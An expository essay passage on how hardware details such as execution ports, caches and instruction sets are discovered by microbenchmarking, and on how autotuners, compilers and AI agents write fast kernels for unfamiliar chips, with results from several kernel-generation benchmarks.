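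### Finding out which unit runs which instruction

A modern processor core can start several instructions in the same cycle because it has several execution units, which it reaches through *ports*. Some instructions can use any of several ports and some only one. If a loop consists mostly of instructions that need port 1, the other ports stand idle, and a programmer who knows this can often substitute instructions that use other ports. Abel and Reineke found that Intel's manuals do not list which ports an instruction can use and give timings only for "commonly-used instructions".

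Abel and Reineke's tool measures these things automatically. To find an instruction's delay, it runs a chain of copies in which each needs the result of the one before, as in pointer chasing. Finding which ports an instruction can use is harder. Suppose an instruction consists of two steps, and the processor's built-in event counters show that on average one step runs on port 0 and one on port 5. Each step may have its own port, or both may be able to use either port and happen to spread out evenly. To tell which, the tool keeps port 0 busy with instructions that can run nowhere else. If one of the steps still runs on port 0, that step can't use port 5. The method worked on nine generations of Intel processors, with over 3,000 instruction variants on the newer ones, and it found inaccuracies in Intel's manuals and errors in Intel's own analysis software.

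It depends on counters for each port, which many processors from other makers lack. Ritter and Hack's PMEvo needs only running times. It times each instruction alone and then in pairs. If two instructions each take one cycle alone, they compete for the same port if the pair takes two cycles, but not if it takes one. Most cases are less clear-cut, so the program generates 100,000 random guesses about which instruction uses which ports, recombines them, and keeps those that best predict the measured times with the fewest parts. On an Intel chip, its final guess predicted the speed of new instruction sequences with an average error of 14.7 per cent. Three tools that use Intel's information or the port counters had errors of 8 to 10 per cent. PMEvo also worked on an AMD chip and an ARM chip without such counters.

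The guess may be wrong about the circuits and still help someone who wants faster code, because that person needs accurate predictions of speed. Ritter and Hack point out that more than one arrangement of ports usually fits the timings. For one family of Intel instructions, PMEvo's arrangement differed from the real one but predicted the measured speeds better, because something other than the ports was slowing those instructions down.

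A complete map takes much longer than a few microseconds. Derumigny and colleagues' tool ran about a million small tests on each of two processors, which took eight hours on an Intel chip and six on an AMD one, plus two hours of calculation each time. PMEvo's measurements for the ARM chip took 74 hours. But a kernel may use only 20 or so different instructions. PMEvo's scheme needs at most 400 tests for 20 instructions, which would take four seconds at 10 ms each, not counting compilation and repeats.

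### Dissecting a GPU

Researchers have studied GPUs in this way since about 2010. *Demystifying the Nvidia Ampere Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Instruction-level Analysis* (2022) credits Wong and colleagues with the first such microbenchmarks. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) extends the work to NVIDIA's recent chips.

Jia, Maggioni and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking*, show how much faster code can run when it is tuned to details of the hardware. A GPU core keeps the numbers it is working on in registers, which on Volta are divided into two banks. An instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third can read at most two of them from the same bank in one cycle, so it has to wait if all three are in one bank. NVIDIA's compiler sometimes put them there, so Jia and colleagues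 reassigned the registers by hand in the inner part of a matrix multiplication. This raised its speed from 132 to 152 billion operations a second per core, a gain of 15.4 per cent. To do this, they first had to work out how Volta encodes its instructions.

In one experiment, Jia and colleagues used a few timings to work out the hidden rule that assigns threads to the four processing blocks of a Volta core. The core runs threads in groups of 32, numbered from 0. The researchers ran two busy groups at a time and tried different pairs. Groups 0 and 5 together reached 66 billion operations a second, and so did nearly every other pair, but groups 0 and 4 reached only 42 billion. The same happened with 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7. Groups whose numbers differ by four evidently share a block, so a group's block is the remainder when its number is divided by four. A program therefore needs at least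 four groups, or 128 threads, to use the whole core.

Jia and colleagues warn that such optimisations take a lot of human effort, that someone has to repeat the discovery work for every new architecture, and that the effort may not be worthwhile for most programs. An AI system that could do the work cheaply would make them worthwhile for more programs, even if it learned nothing that a patient engineer couldn't.

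### A chip without a manual

Apple's Neural Engine, an accelerator in iPhone chips since 2017 and Mac chips since 2020, is a hard test of the optimistic view because it has almost no public documentation. Apple publishes no instruction set for it. Programs normally reach it through Core ML, a software framework that chooses whether to run the work on the Neural Engine, the GPU or the ordinary processor, and does not report its choice.

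In early 2026 a programmer who writes under the name maderix bypassed Core ML to reach the private software underneath, with help from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model. maderix's *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 1* describes the reverse engineering, benchmarks and code as the joint work of the human and the model, "working as a pair". The project is good evidence that a model can help with such work, but because the work was shared, it is weak evidence about what the model could have done alone.

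In *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, maderix reports several useful things the pair learned by timing the engine. Starting any job takes about 0.095 ms, so small jobs spend most of their time waiting to start. A matrix multiplication runs about three times as fast if the programmer rewrites it as a convolution, an operation from image processing that can give the same result. A single operation uses about 30 per cent of the engine's capacity, while a chain of 32 or more reaches 94 per cent.

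They also estimated the size of the engine's fast memory, much as in the invented table above. A multiplication that needed 24 MB of data ran at 5.7 trillion operations a second, and one that needed 96 MB ran at 4.0 trillion. maderix concluded that the memory holds roughly 32 MB, though these two timings alone would fit any size between 24 and 96 MB.

A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site, asked why a non-expert should trust an analysis made with an AI. The doubt was partly justified. Apple advertises 38 trillion operations a second for the M4's engine. Part 2 called this figure deeply misleading because it found 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones, and it put the true peak at 19 trillion. *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) repeated the finding and said it debunked Apple's claim, although Kumaresan's own system did not yet support 8-bit numbers. But the project's later notes, *ANE Training*,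 report 35.1 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 18.6 trillion with 16-bit ones, so Apple's figure was nearly right. The faster program also kept the intermediate results between layers in 8 bits, which halved the traffic in the on-chip memory. The first measurement may have been accurate for the program that maderix timed, but it did not show that no faster program was possible.

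Kumaresan then catalogued 20 restrictions on programs for the engine, 14 of them new. Most came to light when something failed. Some failures produced an error message, but others gave wrong answers without warning. For example, the engine matches a program's inputs to their names in alphabetical order, so a programmer who supplies them in another order gets a result computed from the wrong data. Timing a program does not reveal such mistakes. Kumaresan checked the finished language model against the same model on the ordinary processor, and both produced the same 64 tokens.

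The two projects' accounts of error code 0x1d show how much depends on trying the right variation. *ANE Training* lists as a limitation that programs with more than one input fail with this code, and works around it by packing everything into a single input. Kumaresan got the same code but found that programs with several inputs do run as long as all the inputs take up the same amount of memory. Both projects probably had the same problem.

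*Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) gives the fullest account of the engine. Bryngelson used an AI tool to help write the text but did the reverse engineering without it, by taking measurements and decompiling Apple's software (turning it back into readable code). One test, which needs no clock, checked how the engine stores running totals. The engine multiplies 16-bit numbers, and a total kept in that format stops growing at about 2,000 when ones are added repeatedly, because the format cannot represent the next whole number. The engine added 16,000 ones and got exactly 16,000, so it must keep its totals in a wider format. Bryngelson also found that some operations that Apple's software lists as available, such as three-dimensional convolution, never run on the engine.

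Even with this knowledge, no one's language model came close to the engine's peak. The training program in *ANE Training* uses only about 5 to 9 per cent of the engine's capacity. When Kumaresan ran GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it produced 170 tokens a second on the Neural Engine and 283 on the ordinary processor, mainly because passing data to the engine and back takes a long time. A system that could choose where to run would benefit from learning that the ordinary processor was faster for this model.

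### What a system needs in order to measure

A system can do this only if someone lets it run its own code on the chip. A language model that can only return text to a user has only the access to its processor that the user gives it. The permission does not have to be very broad. Bryngelson reached the Neural Engine from a program with no special rights, and Ritter and Hack used a clock that any program can read. Abel and Reineke needed broader permission, because only privileged code can set up Intel's event counters.

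The clock can be fairly crude, since a program can repeat a test until it lasts long enough to time accurately. With a clock that ticks every microsecond, a test of 10 ms is accurate to about one part in 10,000. If the clock ticked only every millisecond, the same accuracy would require 10 seconds per test, and the 400 tests for a 20-instruction kernel would take over an hour instead of four seconds. Interference is often a bigger problem, because processors change their own clock speed and other programs interrupt the test. Ritter and Hack switched off the speed changes and took the median of several runs. Abel and Reineke blocked interruptions. They also timed 10 copies of the code, then 110, and subtracted the first time from the second to remove the fixed time needed to start and stop the clock.

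The system also needs a way to load low-level programs. Someone who can reach the Neural Engine only through Core ML can't be sure that a timing measures the Neural Engine at all. The private route avoids this problem, but Bryngelson reports that it breaks when Apple updates its operating system, so an AI that relied on it might have to work out how to get access again.

Finally, the system has to know what to test. PMEvo relies on a person to supply a list of the chip's instructions and the number of its ports. A tool's assumptions can also mislead it. Derumigny and colleagues' program looks for the explanation with the fewest shared resources. On code from a standard benchmark, this gave an error of 7.8 per cent for the Intel chip but 29.9 per cent for the AMD one. The AMD chip has separate pipelines for whole-number and floating-point work, which the program failed to separate properly,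 so it underestimated how fast code would run. An engineer who had read a general description of the chip would have known to test for the split. A system without that knowledge can still try many versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, as autotuning programs do.

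## Fast code without understanding the chip

The arguments of the last two sections assume that a system must get facts about a chip before it can use the chip well. A third view is that the optimiser can do without most of those facts. It can time many versions of a program and keep the fastest, without finding out why it is fastest. For some computations, it can use an algorithm that suits a cache of any size. Or it can leave the details to a compiler, which translates source code into the chip's instructions. All three methods are older than today's language models.

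### Keeping the fastest version

ATLAS (Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software), an autotuner from the 1990s, produces the BLAS, a standard set of vector and matrix routines that processor makers usually tuned by hand. Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000) write in *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* that hand-tuning typically took highly trained people many months for each machine, whereas ATLAS could adapt to a new machine in hours.

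ATLAS starts with a few microbenchmarks. They estimate the size of the smallest cache, the number of registers, the delay of the arithmetic units and whether the processor can multiply and add in one instruction. ATLAS uses the answers only to narrow down what to try, so rough ones will usually do. For example, it tests only cache sizes that are powers of two, and would probably take a 48 KB cache for a 32 KB one. A code generator then writes versions of a small matrix multiplication in the language C, and ATLAS times them in stages:

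1. It tries a range of tile sizes, with provisional guesses for everything else.
2. It tries every way of sharing out the registers that their number allows.
3. It tries the tile sizes again, along with different gaps between each multiplication and the addition that uses its result, and different amounts of unrolling (writing out several rounds of a loop in full).

ATLAS tunes its settings in stages, one at a time, which saves time but can miss a good combination. With 17 tile sizes, 20 register layouts, 6 gaps and 10 amounts of unrolling, this would take 53 tests, compared with 20,400 to try every combination. A typical installation took one to two hours for each number format.

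ATLAS can tune code for a chip without measuring every feature that affects speed. Too much unrolling makes a program overflow the instruction cache. ATLAS doesn't measure that cache, but it times several amounts of unrolling, and the ones that overflow run slower. Whaley and colleagues also describe a new Sun processor with 32 registers, for which the first available C compiler could use only 16. The best code ATLAS found used about 16 registers with that compiler and more when a better one appeared. Code tuned from the data sheet would have been planned for 32 registers, and the first compiler would have had to keep moving numbers out to memory.

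FFTW, a library for Fourier transforms, searches among algorithms as well as settings. A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and the usual fast method breaks a large transform into smaller ones. A transform of 65,536 points (2¹⁶) can go through a series of power-of-two steps in 32,768 ways, not counting the choice of memory order. To avoid timing them all, FFTW finds the fastest plan for each smaller size once and reuses it inside the larger ones, which leaves 136 choices in this simplified case. The shortcut can miss the best plan, because a small transform may run at a different speed inside a larger one.

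In *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3*, Frigo and Johnson tested FFTW against more than 50 other programs and found it generally faster than the freely available ones and comparable to the libraries that processor makers had tuned. Its plan for the 65,536-point transform used steps of 32, 8, 16 and 16 on a Pentium 4, and 4, 32, 16 and 32 on a PowerPC G5. When Frigo and Johnson ran each machine's plans on the other, at least a third of the transforms were 20 per cent slower or more, and the worst was 40 per cent slower. FFTW can also choose a plan by counting operations instead of timing them. On the G5, plans chosen this way were a median of 20 per cent slower than timed ones, and at most 72 per cent slower.

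Some of the plans surprised Frigo and Johnson, who wrote the program. On large transforms, for example, FFTW often copied the whole input to the output before working on the copy, which often raised the speed by 20 per cent or more. They could usually make up an explanation afterwards, but because they could not predict the plans, they admitted that "we do not really understand the planner's choices". Both knew a great deal about processors, so this is good evidence that a search can find fast code that its designers would not have thought of.

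In *The art of FFT benchmarking*, Bernstein, who had written a rival library, called FFTW's early benchmarks "highly deceptive" because they left out every library written specially for the Pentium, and said that FFTW had never matched the best code on that chip. The complaint concerns the 1997 version, and the later tests on the Pentium 4 did include Intel's own libraries.

### Search against a model

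Someone who knows how a processor works might be able to calculate the settings with a formula instead of searching for them. In *Is Search Really Necessary to Generate High-Performance BLAS?*, Yotov, Li and colleagues tested this by replacing ATLAS's search with a model. They kept the same code generator, so any difference in speed came from the settings alone.

The model starts from careful measurements of the caches, the registers and the arithmetic units, and calculates each setting from them. For tile size, the previous section used the rule that three square tiles must fit in the cache. Yotov and colleagues point out that, with the loops in the right order, only one whole tile has to stay there, along with one column of the second tile and a single number of the third. If a tile has N numbers on a side, the rule in its simplest form is:

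N² + N + 1 ≤ the number of values that the cache holds

The invented 32 KB cache holds 8,192 four-byte numbers, so the tile can be 90 numbers on a side instead of 52. Corrections for real caches make the tile slightly smaller.

The table gives the results for the small matrix multiplication on seven of the ten machines in the study.

| Machine | Speed with the model's settings, compared with search |
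|---|---|
| DEC Alpha 21264 | 7% slower |
| IBM Power 3 | 3% slower |
| IBM Power 4 | 2% slower |
| SGI R12K | 4% slower |
| Sun UltraSPARC IIIi | 17% faster |
| Intel Itanium 2 | 55% slower |
| AMD Opteron 240 | 38% slower |

The model beat ATLAS on the UltraSPARC because ATLAS had measured the cache as 16 KB instead of 64 KB. ATLAS therefore never tried a tile larger than 44, although 84 was better. A search can work from rough measurements as long as they don't exclude the best answer.

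The model did not account for the Itanium keeping no floating-point numbers in its smallest cache. It picked a tile size of 30 to suit that cache, which was far too small. ATLAS chose 80, the largest size in its range, but a tile of about 360, sized for the third-level cache, was faster and came close to the top speed.

The Opteron result is the most interesting one for this question because ATLAS's search found good settings before anyone could explain them. Two of the settings looked like mistakes. One was meant for processors with a combined multiply-add instruction, which the Opteron lacks, and the other seemed to need more than the chip's eight registers. Yotov and colleagues worked out why the code was still fast. The Opteron reorders instructions as it runs them and has extra, hidden registers for temporary results, so a program does better to use its eight visible registers for a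 larger tile and leave the ordering to the hardware. When the researchers gave their model the two settings, the gap between its code and ATLAS's closed, and they added a rule for such chips to the model.

Yotov and colleagues' claim that their model finds near-optimal settings on all ten machines is fair for most of them, but it holds for the Itanium and the Opteron only once someone has noticed what the model left out. The model's calculation took no measurable time, while ATLAS's search took from 8 minutes on the Alpha to more than 8 hours on the Itanium. But models built by hand require a deep understanding of both the processor and the algorithm, and can take years to devise, as Singh and Weaver note in *Learning Models in Self-Optimizing Systems*.

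### Algorithms with nothing to tune

Some algorithms use a cache well without a setting for its size. Frigo, Leiserson and colleagues introduced them for several common tasks in *Cache-Oblivious Algorithms*. Demaine's *Cache-Oblivious Algorithms and Data Structures* describes such algorithms as "only knowing the existence of a hierarchy" of memories, not the sizes of those memories.

Matrix multiplication shows how this works. The program cuts each of two square matrices into quarters, which turns one large multiplication into eight smaller ones, and adds the results in pairs. It splits each of the eight in the same way and repeats this until the pieces are tiny. Eventually, the two pieces being multiplied and their result fit into the cache together, and all the smaller steps inside that multiplication can run without fetching more data. The same program works with a larger cache, where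 the pieces fit after fewer halvings.

Suppose each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of four-byte numbers, and the invented chip has a 32 KB cache with 64-byte lines.

- After seven halvings the pieces have 32 numbers on a side. Three of them take up 12 KB, so they fit. (One halving earlier they would have needed 48 KB.)
- Loading the three pieces takes 192 lines.
- There are 128 × 128 × 128, or about 2.1 million, multiplications of this size, so the program fetches about 400 million lines in total.

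A simple program that works along the rows of one matrix and down the columns of the other would fetch about 69 billion lines, because nearly every step down a column needs a new line. The halving program also benefits from the chip's second cache, which holds at least 1 MB. Pieces with 256 numbers on a side fit there, so only about 50 million of its fetches have to go to main memory.

For matrices with n numbers on a side, a cache that holds Z numbers and lines of L numbers, the number of cache misses grows no faster than:

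1 + n²/L + n³/(L√Z)

The second term counts the cache misses from reading each matrix once, and the third counts the misses from fetching the same numbers again. No program that does the same n³ multiplications can reduce the total by more than a constant factor, even if its author knows the cache size.

The proof assumes an ideal cache, which can store any line anywhere and, when full, discards the line that the program will need last. That would require knowledge of the future. The cache must also be "tall", meaning that its size Z is at least of the order of L², where L is the length of a line. Otherwise a square piece, whose rows lie far apart in memory, would fill the cache with long lines of mostly irrelevant data. However, Frigo, Leiserson and colleagues (2012) prove that a cache which discards the least recently used data can stand in for the ideal one, and that an algorithm which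 is optimal for two levels of memory is also optimal for more.

Tuned code is still often faster, partly because the bound ignores constant factors. In the example, a programmer who knew the cache size could use tiles of 52, which need about 250 million fetches instead of 400 million. The bound also counts only cache misses. A program that kept halving down to single numbers would spend most of its time on bookkeeping, so a fast program has to stop at some size and switch to code carefully written for the processor's registers and instructions.

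FFTW is a fair test of the theory, since Matteo Frigo worked on both. The theory recommends breaking a transform of n points into pieces of about √n points, but Frigo and Johnson found that steps of limited size generally ran faster. They add that FFTW times its plans to avoid relying on such predictions. The theory did help with FFTW's small building blocks. The program that writes them treats the registers as a kind of cache and orders the instructions accordingly. These blocks are the same for every machine, and Frigo and Johnson report that they were no slower than machine-specific ones from SPIRAL, another autotuner.

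Accelerators are less suited to this approach. A cache manages its contents automatically, but on a GPU the program has to copy each tile into the scratchpad and reserve space for it, so a person or tool must choose a tile size.

### Knowledge held in a compiler

A programmer who uses a compiler does not need to know a chip's instructions, because the people who wrote the compiler have already described them to it. LLVM, the framework behind many compilers, generates much of its own code for each processor from files that list the processor's instructions and what they do. The files can also include delays and ports, which help the compiler order the instructions well. The list of instructions can come from a manual, but somebody may have to measure the delays and ports with the kind of tool described in the previous section.

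Apache TVM is an open-source compiler for machine-learning programs. In June 2026 its developers released TIRx, a language and compiler for writing kernels. The programmer states where each tile is stored and names an operation, such as copying a tile or multiplying two of them, and the compiler chooses the instruction (Apache TVM, 2026). The programmer can write "copy" or "multiply" whichever instruction the chip needs. A recent NVIDIA chip, for example, uses one instruction to copy a tile from main memory to the scratchpad and another to copy it from the scratchpad to the registers. A different accelerator may have its own instruction for multiplying tiles.

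TIRx's developers deliberately left some decisions to the kernel's author, including where to place data and how to coordinate the threads. New instructions and kinds of memory often appear before any compiler can use them well automatically. TIRx therefore first offers a new feature as a thin wrapper around a single instruction, and the developers build a general operation on top once people have settled on how to use it. As a result, the compiler has the least built-in support for the newest chips, which are the ones an AI system would most need help with.

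TVM's developers argue that AI agents should work through a compiler like this one. An agent that writes code directly for the chip has to compile a kernel, run it, check its answers and time it to find out whether it is any good. A compiler that can analyse the program's structure can give useful feedback much sooner, by checking whether the program is well formed, whether two threads might use the same data in the wrong order and whether a simulation gives the right values.

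The developers of the Apache TVM compiler describe four levels at which an AI agent can help optimise code for a chip. Many current agents are at the first level, where they adjust a kernel that an expert has already optimised. At the second, an agent picks candidates from a set of possible programs that people have defined, much as TVM's older automatic search does. At the third, it helps to define that set, following rules that people provide. At the fourth, it would build the set itself from hardware documentation, small experiments and the compiler's feedback. An AI system working on an unfamiliar chip without human help would need something like the fourth level, which the developers present as a long-term goal.

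In tests on NVIDIA's B200, several large matrix multiplications written in TIRx ran at 95 to 99 per cent of the speed of the best competing library. A kernel can therefore go through this compiler and lose very little speed. The developers also argue that TIRx helps agents write better kernels, but so far they have not supported this with test results.

There is also evidence for letting agents write lower-level code. maderix reports in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* that NVIDIA's agents spent seven days improving attention kernels for the B200. The resulting kernels were 3.5 per cent faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4. But even code in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language, has to go through NVIDIA's compiler, so agents that do without TVM still depend on what NVIDIA's engineers put into their tools.

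### A circuit that fitted one piece of silicon

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran a search that used far less knowledge of its hardware than ATLAS or FFTW did. His search, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), used an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire by loading a string of bits into it. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells. A string of 1,800 bits set the wiring, and the circuit had no clock to keep the cells in step.

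A genetic algorithm began with random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, measured how well the circuit told the tones apart, and made new strings by combining and altering the best. After a few thousand rounds it had a circuit that did the job well. The algorithm contained no description of how the cells worked. Because it tested every circuit on the real chip, it could also use physical effects that a simulation would have left out.

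Thompson's final circuit evidently relied on physical effects outside its wiring. Some cells had no wired path to the part that produced the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They must have influenced the other cells in some other way, perhaps through the shared power supply. A conventional designer would avoid relying on such effects because they can make a circuit less reliable. Thompson's circuit performed less well in a different corner of the same chip, and it worked properly only within a limited range of temperatures.

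This risk is much lower for kernels. A plan that FFTW made for a Pentium 4 may run slowly on a G5, but it still gives the right answer because it uses only operations that both machines carry out correctly. Thompson's circuit had no such guarantee, so moving it could make it less accurate as well as slower.

### What people had already supplied

All these methods work with little information about the chip. If a search picks one of 32,768 plans, its choice can reflect at most 15 bits of information about the machine. This is consistent with McCabe's theorem, since the search got those bits by timing plans on the machine. But so few bits are enough only because people had already made sure that every plan gives the right answer and that some plans are fast.

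Neither ATLAS's code generator nor the C compilers of the time could produce the Pentium 4's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. The best code that ATLAS's search found ran at about 1.5 billion operations a second. Yotov and colleagues report that kernels experts had written by hand with those instructions reached 3.3 billion. A longer search would not have helped, because none of the versions it could try contained the instructions. Frigo and Johnson recognise the same limit in FFTW, whose way of describing problems determines which plans it can consider.

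The methods ATLAS combines, such as tiling and unrolling, were also standard ones that people had worked out over decades by thinking about caches and registers. Whaley and colleagues list two assumptions behind ATLAS, a memory with several levels and an adequate C compiler. The compiler matters more, because a bad enough one could make the results extremely poor, while the lack of several memory levels would waste some of ATLAS's work.

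Thompson supplied much less, but the problem was much easier to search. A circuit that distinguished the tones slightly better than chance got a slightly better score, so the algorithm could improve it gradually. Most random changes to a kernel make its answers wrong, and knowing how fast a wrong kernel runs is little help in repairing it.

If an unfamiliar chip comes with a decent compiler, an AI system can generate versions of its kernels, check their outputs and time them. This search may achieve much of the available speed even if the system learns nothing about the hardware. If there is no compiler, the search cannot begin until someone writes one or the system learns the instruction set well enough to write its own.

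## Whether AI systems can program a new chip from its documentation

Writing a compiler for a new chip requires learning the chip's instructions. A capable AI system might be able to learn them from the manual, but this may be difficult because language models learned to program from a vast amount of code for other chips, and a new chip comes with almost none. Several groups have tested how well language models can use a manual.

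### Kernels from an instruction-set manual

The most direct test comes from Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelCraft*. They had language models write kernels in assembly language, where each line is a single instruction to the chip, for three accelerators:

- PLENA, a research design with its own instruction set, which they ran in a simulator;
- AMD's NPU, a real chip that also has its own instruction set;
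- Google's Coral NPU, which they simulated too. It uses RISC-V, an open and widely documented instruction set, along with RISC-V's vector instructions.

Each model received documentation of the instructions, a description of the memory layout and the hardware's settings, such as the size of its matrix unit. It worked as an agent, meaning it could use tools and act on the results. The tools let it save code, check the syntax, run the kernel against known answers, see which outputs were wrong, count instructions and search the documentation. It had 15 rounds for a single operation, 20 for a combination of operations and 25 for a whole block of a model. It attempted each task in five versions, mostly of increasing size.

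SiLU is one of the easier operations. It turns each number x into x ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). On PLENA, the arithmetic takes five vector instructions inside a loop: subtract x from zero, take the exponential, add one, take the reciprocal and multiply by x. A model that knows the formula can find each step in the manual, and GPT-5.2 got all five versions right. Matrix multiplication is harder because the program also has to fetch tiles of the weights from main memory, calculate their addresses and tell the chip how far apart the rows are. GPT-5.2 got four of the five versions right.

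GPT-5.2 was the best of the four models. Its results were:

| Task | PLENA | AMD NPU | Coral NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 37 of 50 | 16 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Combinations, such as attention | 19 of 40 | 3 of 35 | 1 of 10 |
| Whole model blocks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 56 of 100 | 19 of 110 | 35 of 75 |

Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 35, 12 and 29 tasks on the three chips. It also produced the only working model block, on the Coral chip. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 12, 3 and 2 tasks, and DeepSeek R1 completed one on each chip. Some of these failures had little to do with hardware. For example, DeepSeek R1 often used up its allowance on planning and never saved any code. All four models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now.

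Still, GPT-5.2 wrote working attention kernels for PLENA in an instruction set that no ordinary programmer uses. When Nie and colleagues repeated four of the PLENA combinations with the model's extended reasoning switched off, its successes fell from 13 of 20 to none, and it gave up after fewer rounds.

The kernels that worked had mixed results for speed when compared with those from each chip's own compiler. On PLENA, the normalisation kernels ran 1.06 to 1.22 times as fast as the compiler's, but GPT-5.2's SiLU kernel was faster only on the smallest input. On the largest, it took 4,217 cycles, compared with 2,709 for the compiler's kernel. Most of the AMD kernels ran at close to the compiler's speed. The largest gain was on the Coral chip, where Gemini 3 Flash's model block took 4,206 cycles instead of 33,371. The compiler's version repeatedly converted between whole numbers and floating-point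 numbers in its innermost loop. The agent calculated the constants for one step in advance, as whole numbers, so the loop needed no conversions.

Beating a new chip's compiler is a weak test, though. The Coral team also supplied kernels that its engineers had tuned by hand for one type of convolution. On the smallest of three versions, the agent's kernel was 2.5 times as fast as the compiler's but took eight times as many cycles as the engineers'. On the largest, it took 5.5 million cycles, twice as many as the compiler's and 63 times as many as the engineers'. So these agents could often write kernels that gave the right answers on a new chip, but for this operation the kernels ran at a small fraction of the speed the chip could reach.

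### What the documentation contributes

A model could in principle succeed on these tasks by trial and error and hardly use the manual. To find out, Nie and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 thinner versions of the documentation. Adding up its results on four tasks per chip (the tasks differ between chips) gives:

| Documentation | PLENA | AMD NPU | Coral NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax of the instructions only | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
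| With examples of use and delays | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| With full descriptions of behaviour | 15 of 20 | not tested | not tested |

Documentation clearly matters, and a list of commands alone is inadequate. On PLENA, GPT-5.2 never got multi-head attention (several attention computations side by side) to work from the syntax alone, but with examples it succeeded in three of five versions. Removing the tool that searches the documentation cut its successes on another set of PLENA tasks from 11 of 20 to 4. Removing the file on memory layout cut them from 5 of 10 to 2 on PLENA and from 4 of 10 to 1 on AMD's chip.

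But besides a manual, the agents had outlines of assembly programs, rules for tiling, debugging checklists and warnings about common mistakes. When the researchers removed this advice, GPT-5.2's successes fell from 7 in 10 to 4 on PLENA and from 7 to none on the Coral chip. Giving GPT-5.2 a working attention kernel for PLENA raised its successes on a related kind of attention from 1 in 5 to 4. For the main AMD results, the agents already had a worked example, a matrix multiplication, because AMD's documentation was so thin.

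These samples are small, with five attempts at each task. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger one, with 50 problems and up to 144 programs per problem from each method. It tested models on Google's TPU v6e using Pallas, a language for writing TPU kernels. TPUs are not new, but few people write Pallas, so models' training data contains far less of it than of CUDA. Pallas also has rules that a GPU programmer would not guess, such as limits on the sizes of the blocks a program can divide its data into.

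Tschand and colleagues first gave Gemini 3 Flash no documentation beyond a few facts about the chip. The model wrote a program, received the error messages and timings, and tried again. Only 5.8 per cent of its programs were correct, and it solved 32 of the 50 problems. Most failures came from calling Pallas functions that do not exist or misusing real ones. The researchers then added documentation and changed nothing else about the search. The share of correct programs rose to 37.3 per cent, and the model solved 48 problems.

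An existing tool, Autocomp, condensed Google's public documentation into a summary of the hardware, a reference to Pallas functions, annotated examples and a list of rules, so nobody had to write this material specially for the model. A language model then chose the parts relevant to each problem. This result is the best evidence for the optimist in this section, although about 60 per cent of the programs written with documentation still failed because of Pallas errors or crashes. The result also fits the pessimist's point that feedback alone is not enough, since an error message shows that a program broke a rule but often not what the rule is.

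Tschand and colleagues conclude that relevant documentation helps more than a larger model, but their own figures make this less clear. On five of the problems, they also tested a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without documentation, it got 16.9 per cent of its programs right, against 1.2 per cent for Flash. That is a smaller rise in percentage points than documentation gave Flash on the full benchmark, but a larger one in proportion. Pro's kernels without documentation also ran faster than Flash's with it, averaging 2.43 times the speed of Google's XLA compiler against 1.59 times for Flash. With documentation, Pro reached 3.82 times. On these five problems, the model with more built-in knowledge needed the documentation less but still gained a lot from it.

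Hand-tuned kernels exist for eight of the 50 problems and average 2.08 times XLA's speed. Flash reached 1.34 times XLA's speed with documentation, and 1.60 times when it also used Autocomp's more structured search, which starts optimising for speed as soon as it has a correct kernel. Autocomp beat the hand-tuned kernels on two problems but found no correct kernel for two kinds of attention used when serving many users at once. For one of those, the hand-tuned kernel is almost seven times as fast as XLA's.

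### A new chip behind a familiar language

Meta designs its own accelerators, called MTIA, and the public code that language models learn from contains almost nothing about them. *KernelEvolve* (Meta's KernelEvolve team, 2025) describes an agent that writes kernels for these chips and for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. The agent draws on a library of files containing each chip's constraints, optimisation advice and sample code. At each step it retrieves what seems relevant, then writes, tests and profiles a kernel.

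The team tested 160 standard operations on the three kinds of chip, and the agent produced a correct kernel in all 480 cases. The largest speed-up over the PyTorch version was 17 times, on MTIA. Meta estimates that an expert takes two to eight weeks to write a kernel and the agent takes hours. Even a fairly slow kernel can be useful, because Meta may have to run part of a model on separate servers if the accelerator lacks a single operation. For one model, this split raised the response time of the slowest 1 per cent of requests from at least 61 ms to at least 97 ms.

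This result looks far better than GPT-5.2's on PLENA, but the agent had an easier task because it didn't have to learn a new instruction set. It wrote mainly in Triton, a language in which the programmer describes work on whole tiles, and Meta had already built a compiler that turns Triton into MTIA's instructions. The agent still had to learn which tile sizes and memory patterns suit the chip.

An AI agent that programs one chip well may do badly on another, even in the same programming language. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing kernels in Triton for the same 110 operations on six makes of hardware. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.6, got 92 per cent of them right on NVIDIA's chip and between 83 and 96 per cent on the others. AutoKernel, an agent built specially for kernels, running the model GLM-5.0, fell from 87 per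 cent on NVIDIA's chip to 25 per cent on one from Iluvatar CoreX.

Some of these failures came from the compilers. The compiler for Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, rejects certain programs that mix 32-bit and 64-bit whole numbers, and Iluvatar's sometimes hung or crashed. A general Triton manual does not help with these problems. Opus 4.6 coped, but it used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the five other platforms as on NVIDIA. On one platform, which the researchers could not name, its correct kernels ran at only 0.18 times the speed of the built-in versions, compared with 0.86 times on NVIDIA.

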